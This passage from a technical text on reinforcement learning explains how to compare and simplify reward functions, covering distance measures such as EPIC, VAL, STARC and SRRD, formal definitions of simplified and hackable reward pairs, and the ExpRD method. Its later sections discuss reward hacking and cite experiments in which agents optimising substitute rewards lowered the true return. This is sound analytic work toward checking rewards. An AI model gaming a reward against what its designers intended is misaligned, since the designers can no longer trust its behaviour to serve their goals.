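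VAL requires $V^\pi$ and the ability to sample next states, but not the transition probabilities. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing a value function takes far more computation than EPIC's averages and can take about as much as learning a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The objection is serious in large environments, where the user has to train a network to approximate $V^\pi$ for each reward. But the policy stays fixed, so the user doesn't have to find a good one and can't mistake a failure to optimise for a fault in the reward.

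For a language model that gives one response to a prompt, VAL takes the response's score and subtracts $V^\pi(x)$, the average score of the responses that $\pi$ gives to prompt $x$. This subtraction is a prompt shift, so the standard form is unsafe for selecting data across prompts.

### The smallest reward in the class

Another way to pick a representative is to take the member with the smallest norm, which Skalse and colleagues call *minimal*. With the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared rewards, this member exists and is unique. On the chain, let $a$ and $b$ be the potentials of A and B, with $\Phi(G) = 0$. The sum to minimise is

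$$(0.1a)^2 + (0.9b - a)^2 + (0.1b)^2 + (0.9a - b)^2 + (1-b)^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives two linear equations,

$$1.82a = 1.8b, \qquad 2.82b - 1.8a = 1,$$

with the solution $a \approx 0.951$ and $b \approx 0.962$. No search is necessary, because the derivative of a square is linear. The L1 norm has no such formula.

The table compares this form with the others. The EPIC column weights the three states equally, and the DARD and VAL columns weight the available moves equally.

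| Transition | Goal reward | EPIC | DARD | VAL | Smallest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −0.100 | 0 | −0.060 | −0.095 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.060 | −0.086 |
| B to B | 0 | −0.133 | −0.133 | −0.073 | −0.096 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.433 | −0.333 | −0.193 | −0.106 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

The smallest-norm form is the hardest to interpret. All five transitions have non-zero rewards, the correct move from A looks almost as bad as waiting there, and the move that reaches the goal has the reward closest to zero. This happens because the L2 norm squares each reward, so one reward of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while four rewards of 0.1 add only 0.04 in total. Minimizing it therefore spreads a single large reward over many small ones, whereas the sparsity penalty was meant to concentrate it.

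With a potential of 1 at both A and B, the goal reward becomes exactly −0.1 for every move except the one into G, which gets 0. This is much easier to read than the minimal form because it amounts to one rule, "lose 0.1 for each step until you arrive". Its norm is 0.200, close to the smallest possible norm of 0.196. The minimal form replaces that rule with five numbers that look unrelated, and a reader may waste time wondering why going back to A is worse than waiting at B.

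EPIC treats G as a state in which the agent stays forever, and the form in the EPIC column also gives −0.1 for each step spent there. Dropping those steps because the episode is over changes the task, and a wasted step then lowers the return by 0.171 instead of 0.09.

None of this matters when a computer compares two forms, which should be unique and take little computation to produce. A form meant for people to read should also draw attention to what the reward is about, and the formulas aren't designed to do that.

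### Turning forms into distances

EPIC compares two standard forms by their Pearson correlation $\rho$, taken over a chosen set of transitions called the coverage distribution:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

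STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards. For each of two rewards, the user computes a standard form $c(R)$ that removes shaping and S'-redistribution, then divides it by its norm to remove scale. The distance is how far apart the two results are. VAL is one choice for $c$, and the user can choose among several norms.

A useful distance should say something about regret, and Skalse and colleagues set two tests. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under $R_1$ and $R_2$. A distance $d$ is *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ likes policy $\pi_2$ at least as much as $\pi_1$,

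$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left-hand side is the return lost under $R_1$ by switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. The bracket is the gap in return between the best and worst policies, so the bound limits the share of the available return that is lost. If a sound distance is small, switching to a policy that $R_2$ prefers can lose only a small share of that return.

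A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that some pair of policies, with $\pi_2$ again at least as good as $\pi_1$ under $R_2$, satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

A large complete distance means that some such switch really would be costly. (The definition also requires a distance of zero when neither reward distinguishes between any policies.)

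Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. Such a distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors.

The constants matter in practice, though. Suppose the user normalises by the gap between the best and worst policies and takes the largest difference on any transition as the distance. The steps of the proof then give $U = 2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 20, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.05. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance must be below 0.005. Normalising this way also requires finding the best and worst policies, which a distance was meant to avoid. Other norms take less computation, but then someone has to work out $U$ for the environment.

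### Why EPIC fails the stricter test

EPIC has a regret bound of its own. Gleave and colleagues show that the return lost under $R_A$ by following an optimal policy for $R_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, $K$ times each transition's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability under either optimal policy. So $K$ must be large if an optimal policy often makes a transition that has low probability under the coverage distribution.

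This bound depends on the size of the reward, $\|R_A\|_2$, where soundness uses the gap between the best and worst policies. A reward can have huge entries that average out and leave almost nothing at stake. Take the bridge that gets the driver across nine times in ten, and a tunnel that always works and has a reward of 0. Compare these two rewards for the bridge:

| | Crossing | Queue | Average |
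|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 101 | −899 | 1 |
| Second reward | 99 | −901 | −1 |

Under the first reward, always taking the bridge is the best policy and never taking it is the worst, and the second reward reverses this. The entries are almost identical, though, so with all other rewards at 0 and uniform coverage, the EPIC distance is only about 0.001. EPIC's regret bound still holds, but it is at least several hundred, while the largest possible loss is 1. VAL first averages each reward over the odds of each outcome. The averaged rewards favor opposite choices, so VAL gives the maximum distance.

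EPIC also fails completeness. Suppose one reward gives 1 when taking the bridge leads to crossing, 0.1 when it leads to the queue, and 0 for everything else, and a second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Both give a positive average for taking the bridge and zero for anything else, so they rank all policies the same way whatever the odds of crossing, but their EPIC distance is above zero.

These results, which Skalse and colleagues treat as defects, arise partly because EPIC is meant to hold in any environment. Across environments, the two rewards in the table mostly agree. If roadworks make the odds even, for example, they value the bridge at −399 and −401, and both send the driver through the tunnel. Gleave and colleagues also note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and every policy earns the same. STARC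 achieves completeness by fixing the environment. It is the better choice for someone who knows where the reward will be used. Otherwise, they have to accept EPIC's weaker guarantee.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The environments had 32 states, 4 actions and random transitions, with $\gamma = 0.95$. For each pair, they found the optimal policy for each reward, measured how much that policy lost under the other reward, and averaged the two losses to get the regret. The table shows how strongly some of the distance measures correlated with regret.

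| Standard form | Norms for scaling and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | L2, L2 | 0.618 |
| EPIC | L2, L2 | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2, L2 | 0.782 |
| VAL | L2, L2 | 0.856 |
| VAL | L1, L1 | 0.873 |

Removing the surplus clearly helps. VAL's lead over the other forms is less certain because it depends on the norms. When the team weighted transitions by their probability, EPIC reached 0.830 and DARD reached 0.861, which is above VAL with plain L2 norms. The best result, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that skips the average over next states and relies on weighting to reduce the effect of impossible transitions. Scaling matters even more, since VAL's correlation falls to about 0.15 without it.

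The sample is also not very varied for its size, because it consists of 16 comparisons along the line between the two rewards in each of 3,072 original pairs, from 192 environments. The rewards were mostly independent random numbers for every combination of state, action and next state, so they contained a lot of the variation that VAL averages out, and a learned reward may contain less.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards in a simulated maze, where a policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19. Computed on transitions from random behaviour, the distance from the true reward was 0.036 for a reward learned from numerical labels and 0.069 for one learned from comparisons. Policies trained on these rewards had returns of −5.47 and −5.57. Two rewards learned by AIRL were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had returns of only −27.3 and −30.7. The distances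 also separated good rewards from bad in a second maze with the wall moved.

The team then designed a reward, called Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 under random behaviour and almost zero under expert behaviour, because neither visits the spot much. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. Only a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which gets around the wall and then wanders, gave a large distance, 0.40.

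### What a sampled distance can tell

In small environments a computer can calculate a STARC distance exactly, but in large or continuous ones the user has to estimate the value function and the norms from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous movement that has to touch a target. They compared the task's usual reward with four others, using VAL and L2 norms:

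| Compared with the usual reward | True distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | Unknown | 1.26 |
| A random reward | About 1.41 if unrelated | 1.38 |
| The usual reward with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are far off. Two equivalent rewards appear to be 0.90 apart on a scale that ends at 2. One explanation is that each form has its own estimation error, which weakens the correlation between the forms and pulls every distance toward 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. This fits the results better than the suggestion by Skalse and colleagues that absolute values in the calculation make all noise positive. That would push estimates up, but the estimate in the last row is too low.

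An estimate like this can rank several simplified rewards by closeness to the original if all of them are compared using the same transitions and settings, but it can't show that any one of them is equivalent. An exactly equivalent reward could score 0.90 in Reacher, and the regret bound would be useless at that distance. Conversely, a dangerous reward such as Mirage can score almost zero if the wrong transitions are used.

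### When most transitions are missing

Choosing transitions is harder for a learned reward, since the user wants wide coverage but can't trust the network on transitions outside its training data. Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC and other baselines did, using learned rewards in two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm.

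Nyanhongo and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which the reward is known only for recorded transitions. The usual estimate of EPIC's averages divides by the number of transitions in a complete dataset, so missing transitions distort it. In a test with eight states, they shaped one constant reward in 1,000 random ways and computed EPIC's value for a single transition each time. Shaping should not change this value, and with complete data it didn't. The value's standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

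Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses more averages, mostly over transitions that the data are likely to contain. Write $\bar R(X \to Y)$ for the average reward on moves from the states in $X$ to those in $Y$. The form is then

$$\begin{aligned}
C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &- \bar R(s \to S_2) \\
&+ \gamma\big[\bar R(s' \to S_1) - \bar R(S_3 \to S_4)\big] \\
&+ \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3 \to S_6) - \bar R(S_2 \to S_6)\big] \\
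&+ \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1 \to S_5) - \bar R(S_4 \to S_5)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ follows $s'$, and $S_2$ follows $s$. $S_3$ is any starting state in the data, and $S_4$ follows it. The averages in the first two lines leave the potentials of these four groups, which the averages in the last two lines cancel. $S_5$ follows $S_1$ and $S_6$ follows $S_2$, and each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their potentials cancel too. Only the moves from $S_3$ to $S_6$ and from $S_4$ to $S_5$ pair states that may not follow one another, and the data will usually contain some of those pairs.

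The paper proves upper bounds on the shaping that each method leaves behind, relative to the largest value its standard form could take. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest reward, the bounds are $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. These relative bounds overstate SRRD's advantage over DARD, because SRRD's formula has eight terms and DARD's has four, which makes SRRD's largest possible value twice as big. In absolute terms, both bounds allow the same leftover shaping, $8M/3$.

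The experiments are better evidence. On 20×20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues drew separate samples from two equivalent rewards, and SRRD's distance approached zero with much less data than EPIC or DARD needed. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards. In another test, a program had to identify which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar known rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 settings and than DARD in 24, although many gains were only a few percentage points. This shows that SRRD groups rewards well, but the test didn't measure regret.

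Someone simplifying a reward model can query it on any transition, so no values are missing. But it is sensible to leave out transitions the network wasn't trained on, and doing so creates the sparse data that SRRD was designed for.

### Checking a simplified reward against the original

The right check depends on how the simplified reward came about and on how much the user knows about the environment.

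1. **Use the potential if there is one.** A search over potentials returns $\Phi$ along with the simplified reward. Add the shaping term to the original reward and compare the result with the simplified reward on new transitions. Check that $\Phi$ is zero at terminal states. Apart from rounding, the two should agree exactly, and no distance is needed.

2. **Bound the effect of any remaining error.** If the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every transition that can occur, each policy's return is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, apart from a constant that all policies share. Switching to a policy that the simplified reward prefers then loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ under the original. Rounding the chain's smallest-norm form to three decimals gives a bound of 0.01, so it can't reverse the direct route's lead of 0.09 over waiting once. Rounding to two decimals gives a bound of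 0.1, which is too weak to prove this, although the direct route does stay ahead.

3. **In a small, known environment, compute VAL exactly.** Use the same policy for both rewards and divide each form by its norm. If the results match, the rewards rank all policies alike. If they don't, the largest differences show which actions to look at.

4. **In a large environment, estimate a distance and run controls.** Add random shaping to the original reward and measure its distance from the original, which shows what a perfect rewrite would score. Reverse the original's sign to find the other end of the scale. Then plant a fault like Mirage and see whether the method notices. A simplified reward that scores no better than the planted fault has not passed.

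5. **Vary the transitions.** Mix random behaviour, expert behaviour and the behaviour of a policy trained on the simplified reward, which is likely to seek out places where that reward pays too much. If the ranking of candidates changes with the mixture, find out which transitions are responsible before trusting it.

6. **Repeat the check if the dynamics will change.** Recompute VAL with the new transition probabilities. If nobody knows what they will be, accept only shaping and positive scaling, and use EPIC or the potential itself to check for them.

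## Leaving terms out of a reward

An exact rewrite keeps every difference in value between policies, apart from the overall scale. If a learned reward contains fifty distinctions that all matter, its simplest equivalent must keep all fifty. Any shorter version must drop some, and the mildest way to do that is to turn some preferences between policies into ties without reversing any.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea a formal definition. With $J_1$ and $J_2$ again standing for expected returns under $R_1$ and $R_2$, the reward $R_2$ is a *simplification* of $R_1$ on a set of policies if, for every two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set,

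$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \Rightarrow J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi'), \qquad J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi') \Rightarrow J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi'),$$

and at least one strict preference becomes a tie. If $R_2$ gives every policy in the set the same return, it is *trivial*. A reward of zero everywhere is a trivial simplification of any reward that distinguishes between policies.

The same paper defines a pair of rewards as *hackable* if the set contains two policies with

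$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*. The name comes from reward hacking, in which training on an imperfect substitute for the true reward raises the return under the substitute but lowers the true return. In an unhackable pair, one reward may both break the other's ties and create new ones, while a simplification can only create new ties.

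### A robot that cleans three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The first four rows below are their examples, and the last two use the same house. Each row lists the rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| Original reward | Changed reward | Result over the eight combinations of rooms |
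|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable, but not a simplification |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Simplification |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 0, 1.5, 2 | Hackable |
| 0.4, 1.5, 2 | 0, 1.5, 2 | Simplification |

In the first row, the original reward gives cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen the same value, but the changed reward gives them different values. In the second row, the original reward gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 2 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the changed reward gives 1 and 0, which reverses their order.

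The next two rows replace the different room values with a count of rooms. The count works when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. When the kitchen is worth 3, it exceeds the combined value of the attic and bedroom, which is 2.5, but the count ranks those two rooms higher.

The fifth row deletes the smallest term, the attic's reward, and this reverses a preference. With that reward, the attic and bedroom together (2.5) beat the kitchen (2). Without it, they are worth 1.5, so the kitchen wins. It is more reliable to compare the deleted term with the differences that the remaining terms leave between options than with the remaining terms themselves. The bedroom and kitchen differ by 0.5, so the attic's reward can be deleted if it is below 0.5, as in the last row. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rough intuition that omitting details is fine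 if all of them together matter less than any detail that remains. That would allow the deletion in the fifth row, because the attic matters less than either of the other rooms.

### What happens when the robot can randomise

Even the deletion in the last row is unsafe if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and bedroom, while another cleans the kitchen 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Their expected rewards are 1.9 and 1.6 under the original reward. Deleting the attic's 0.4 makes them 1.5 and 1.6, which reverses the preference.

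Making the attic's reward smaller does not fix this. If it were 0.001, a robot that cleaned the kitchen with a probability just above 75% would still produce a very small reversal. A robot that randomises can get returns between those of the eight fixed choices, and some of these returns fall inside any gap that a deleted term leaves.

The general argument uses *visit counts*. A policy's discounted visit count $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. If $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for that action, the return is

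$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F_\pi(s,a).$$

This makes the return linear in the visit counts. Each policy is a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and each reward gives the direction in which the return rises fastest. The same shift in visit counts changes the return by the same amount whichever policy it starts from.

The airport driver receives a reward of 1 for arriving and −0.1 for each hard stop. Suppose a change in driving raises the discounted value of arriving by 0.01 but adds one hard stop. This lowers the original return by 0.09, but if an engineer has deleted the penalty, the return rises by 0.01. Even if the original penalty were only 0.001, a change that gained 0.0005 per extra hard stop would lower the original return and raise the return without the penalty.

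Two rewards form an unhackable pair only if no available change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. When a policy can move a little in every direction, this requires the two rewards to point the same way, apart from differences that don't affect how policies are ranked. The rewards are then equivalent, unless one of them is trivial and has no direction. So over the set of all stochastic policies, every unhackable pair consists of equivalent rewards or includes a trivial one, and no reward has a non-trivial simplification. This holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions where every state is reachable.

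Rounding a reward causes the same problem as deleting a term. Skalse and colleagues compare a bell-shaped reward with a step function that looks like a simpler version of it. In a made-up example, three neighbouring states have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which the step function changes to 1, 1 and 0. Under the original reward, staying in the middle state is worth 0.5 per step, less than the 0.55 average from an even gamble between the outer two. After rounding, the middle state is worth 1 and the gamble 0.5, so the preference reverses.

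The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. It covers any set that contains a small region of policies with room to move in every direction. The set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best return contains such a region, as does the set of almost deterministic policies. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the paper, adds the set of policies close to a given base policy. The penalty for drift is meant to keep a language model in such a set during training.

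### When a simplification exists

Finite sets of policies are different because the policies' visit counts have gaps between them. As $R_1$ gradually changes into its opposite, every strict preference eventually reverses, and it must pass through a tie first. If the path avoids trivial rewards, an $R_2$ near the first change in the ranking is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ but not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that every finite set of policies with at least two distinct visit counts allows such a pair.

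With only two policies, if $R_1$ ranks one above the other, any $R_2$ that is neither trivial nor hackable must rank them the same way, so it is equivalent to $R_1$. The argument requires at least three policies whose visit counts don't lie on one line. The set of all deterministic policies meets this condition in every environment larger than one state with two actions.

A simplification must also keep every tie that is already there, which can leave too little freedom to create another. To find out whether one exists on a finite set:

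1. Group the policies that have equal returns under $R_1$.
2. Take the differences in visit counts between policies in the same group, and count how many independent directions these differences span. Call this number $K$.
3. Count the independent directions spanned by the differences between *all* the policies, and call this $D$.

A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

$$K \le D - 2.$$

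The simplified reward must be constant along the $K$ tied directions, which leaves $D-K$ dimensions. If only one dimension is left, every candidate is a multiple of $R_1$, so it is either equivalent to $R_1$, trivial, or the reverse of $R_1$. If two or more are left, we can rotate $R_1$ toward $-R_1$ without making it trivial, and this creates a new tie along the way.

(The theorem as printed counts independent visit-count vectors rather than independent differences between them, which makes $D$ too large by one. It would promise a non-trivial simplification for two policies with different returns, where the only possible tie is trivial.)

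For the cleaning robot, the list of rooms cleaned can replace the visit counts as long as each room has its own reward. Each of the three rooms gives one independent direction, so $D = 3$. Under rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, all eight combinations have different returns, so $K = 0$ and a simplification exists, such as counting rooms. Under rewards of 1, 1 and 1, swapping the attic for the bedroom or the bedroom for the kitchen leaves the return unchanged. These two swaps give $K = 2$, so no further simplification is possible with a separate reward for each room.

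A reward that can depend on the state of all the rooms together can take more forms. It could give 1 for a completely clean house and 0 for anything else, which is simpler than counting the clean rooms. But it gives the same score to a robot that cleans only two of the rooms and one that cleans none.

Skalse and colleagues also enumerated the policy orderings for a world with two states and two actions. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of its four deterministic policies. If any three of the policies have equal value, the fourth must have the same value. Here $D = 2$, so once two policies are tied, no further non-trivial simplification is possible.

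These existence results offer limited practical help. The later summary calls the finite case "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because the new reward can be a slight perturbation of the old one that keeps a finite list of policies in the same order. Such a reward may be no easier to read. The result is more useful where the choice is finite, as when a developer keeps the best of several responses a language model has already written. Dropping a minor term from the score is then safe if it creates only ties and the developer doesn't mind how the ties are broken.

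### Deleting a term that looks like noise

Suppose an engineer simplifies a learned reward and finds one large reward at the goal and small, scattered values everywhere else. Deleting the small values makes the plot much cleaner, but by the theorem it also reverses the ranking of some pairs of stochastic policies. The exception is when the deleted values amount to a change that preserves the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. If the values are smaller, the resulting losses are smaller, but some reversals remain.

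Small rewards can also add up over many steps. Suppose the goal is worth 1, every speckle is between −0.01 and 0.01, and $\gamma = 0.99$. By the regret bound for small errors, switching to a policy that the cleaned reward ranks higher could lose up to 2 under the learned reward, twice the value of the goal. The actual loss would be this large only if the old policy collected a speckle of 0.01 at every step and the new policy collected one of −0.01 at every step.

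The engineer can measure how the deletion affects any policy's return without training anything. Because return is linear in the reward, deleting a term lowers a policy's return by the discounted total of that term along the policy's trajectories. If this total is about the same for all the policies being compared, the deletion barely affects the comparison. If it is much larger for one policy, the term affects how that policy compares with the others, even if it looks faint on the plot.

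The learned reward may still be wrong. If the speckle comes from too little training data, an agent may learn to linger wherever the errors are positive, and deleting the speckle could bring the reward closer to what people wanted. The theorem also applies to the learned and true rewards, which form a hackable pair even before anything is deleted, unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

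One reply is that hackability describes a worst case over pairs of policies, and training may never reach the bad ones. Two reward functions count as a hackable pair even if they conflict only over a strange policy that no algorithm would find, or if the loss is too small to notice. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and stressing that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking. Their example of a harmless conflict is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even if the true reward for that would be far higher. They suggest ignoring conflicts below some size, or weighting them by the chance that training encounters the policies involved.

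The reply is strong against any claim that deleting a small term *will* cause trouble, but it is a weaker reason to delete terms without checking, because training doesn't sample policies at random. Training pushes an agent toward whatever raises the shortened reward, including behaviour that the deleted term would have penalised. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising hand-built substitute rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward which ignores some relevant features can make the true return arbitrarily low, under assumptions that include diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs. Neither result is about removing faint noise, but the second resembles what happens when an engineer mistakes a real penalty for noise and deletes it.

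### Searching for a sparse reward that keeps the best policy

Another approach is to choose in advance what the shorter reward must preserve and make that a constraint. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called ExpRD. The method starts from a task whose reward is zero except at certain goal states, along with that reward's optimal policies, and designs a new reward for training an agent. The new reward should be sparse, which is used as a proxy for being easy to interpret, and should help the agent learn quickly.

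These aims conflict. Shaping a reward with the optimal values makes learning trivial, because the best action in each state then has the highest immediate reward, but it puts non-zero rewards almost everywhere. ExpRD therefore allows non-zero rewards only in the goal states $G$ and in a set $Z$ of at most $B$ other states, and looks for the most informative reward within that budget:

$$\max_{Z,\;\hat R}\; I(\hat R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |Z| \le B, \quad \hat R(s,a) = 0 \text{ for } s \notin Z \cup G, \quad |\hat R(s,a)| \le R_{\max},$$

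$$\hat Q(s,\pi^*(s)) \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,a) + \delta(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a \text{ that was not optimal.}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the target policy, which is optimal under the original reward, and $\hat Q$ is its Q-function under the new reward. The margin $\delta(s)$ is the smallest gap in Q-value between an optimal and a non-optimal action in state $s$ under the original reward. The last constraint keeps the gap for every non-optimal action at least this large under the new reward. An optional term in the objective favours states that an expert considers important.

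The informativeness $I$ measures how soon an agent can see which action is right. Let $\delta_h(s,a)$ be the lead of the target action over action $a$ when only the rewards up to $h$ steps later count, and let $\delta^*(s,a)$ be its lead over the whole future under the original reward. In the version that the team tested,

$$I(\hat R) = -\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\sum_{a} \max\big(0,\; \delta^*(s,a) - \delta_h(s,a)\big),$$

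where the sum covers a chosen set of horizons $h$ and the non-optimal actions $a$. In the A-B-G chain, waiting at A costs 0.09 in the long run, but under the goal reward it looks exactly as good as moving to B if only the immediate reward counts. This adds a shortfall of 0.09. Shaping by the optimal values removes every shortfall and brings $I$ to its maximum of zero.

For a fixed set of states, finding the best reward is a concave problem with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. Choosing the states is the difficult part. ExpRD adds them one at a time, always picking the state that improves the objective most. Devidze and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions and for a slightly modified objective, this greedy method achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible improvement.

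One test of ExpRD used a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, with a single rewarded action at the goal. For comparison, a hand-crafted reward added five subgoals, such as the entrances to rooms, and gave 1 for the optimal action there and −1 for any other. Agents trained on this reward learned suboptimal behaviour. Letting ExpRD choose the values for the same five states fixed the problem. Agents learned about as well when ExpRD used only three states, which it selected without an expert's help.

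In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key on a line, then move to a goal. It failed to learn under the original reward but did much better under an ExpRD reward with a budget of five states in a simplified map of 40 states. That reward included a large bonus for picking up the key. All results were averaged over 40 training runs and scored with the original reward. Devidze and colleagues judged readability by sparsity and by pictures of the rewards, and did not ask people to interpret them.

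### What the constraint guarantees

If the original reward has one best action in every state, any policy that is optimal under an ExpRD reward is also optimal under the original. When several actions tie for best, the constraint has to hold for every optimal policy, because it compares the target action only with actions that were not optimal. If it held for just one optimal policy, a large new reward on another action that had tied for best could lead the agent to a policy that is not optimal under the original reward.

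Deleting a term carries no such guarantee. In the house with rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, the best policy cleans everything, and the runner-up skips the attic and earns 1 less. If we delete the attic's reward, skipping the attic no longer lowers the agent's total, so the agent may settle on a policy that is worse by 1 under the original reward. ExpRD's constraint would reject this change because it requires every other policy to earn at least 1 less than the best one. Even a true simplification can fail the constraint. Deleting an attic reward of 0.4 created only ties between the eight combinations, but one of those ties is between the best policy and the runner-up.

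On the other hand, the constraint would accept some hackable changes. Suppose the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms, the attic and bedroom, are worth 1 and 1.5. Replacing these values with a count of clean rooms still makes cleaning everything the best policy by a margin of 1, so the change passes. A robot with time for the whole house will clean all of it. But if training stops early and the robot has learned to clean only the attic and bedroom, the count will rank it above a robot that cleans only the kitchen, although the original reward ranks them the other way round.

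Applying ExpRD to a learned reward would also require first finding that reward's optimal policies, which takes a lot of computation and is the step that reading a reward was meant to avoid. Devidze and colleagues allow approximate values and offer a version that groups similar states, which guarantees nearly optimal behaviour if the grouping meets certain conditions.

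## Replacing a learned reward with a tree or a linear formula

An engineer can replace an entire learned reward with a model that people can read, instead of deleting parts of it. The replacement can be a linear formula, which is a weighted sum of features, or a decision tree, which uses a series of questions to sort each input into a leaf with a fixed reward.

An engineer can fit a tree or linear formula to the scores of an existing network, which makes it a surrogate, or train it directly on the comparisons that would otherwise have trained a network. A surrogate can misrepresent the network. Training directly on comparisons avoids this problem, but the resulting model can still be wrong about what people want.

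### Fitting a simple model to an existing reward

According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos's 2019 surrogate method fits decision trees to a given reward function and then ranks the features in two ways. The global ranking shows which features matter across all states, using Gini importance, a measure of how much a tree's splits on a feature improve its predictions. The local ranking shows which features matter for the reward in one state. It uses LIME, which makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the resulting scores. Russell and Santos claim that people can trust the features as explanations if the two rankings are well correlated.

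Local and global fits can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Suppose a reward for following another aircraft is highest at a distance of 20 and falls by 1 for each unit nearer or farther. A line fitted around a distance of 30 slopes down, so closer looks better, while a line fitted around a distance of 10 slopes up, so farther looks better. A line fitted evenly to all distances from 0 to 40 is flat, which suggests that distance doesn't matter.

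Agreement between the global and local rankings is also weak evidence that no important feature is missing. A feature that matters only in a few rare states will rank low globally, and also locally in almost every state that anyone checks.

### Growing a reward tree from comparisons

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) trains trees directly on comparisons. It tests the method on four standard control problems, with both real and simulated feedback, and reports some failures as well as successes. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refines the method and applies it to a simulated fast jet. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes the same experiments with more attention to aviation. The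 refined method has four steps.

It begins by treating each flight as a single item and estimating its return. If $g_i$ is the estimate for flight $i$, the method chooses the estimates that minimise

$$\sum_{j \text{ preferred to } i} -\log \sigma(g_j - g_i),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with one free number per flight. It then rescales the estimates and makes them all positive or all negative. This choice of sign can affect behaviour when flights differ in length, because positive rewards favour a flight that lasts and negative rewards favour one that ends early.

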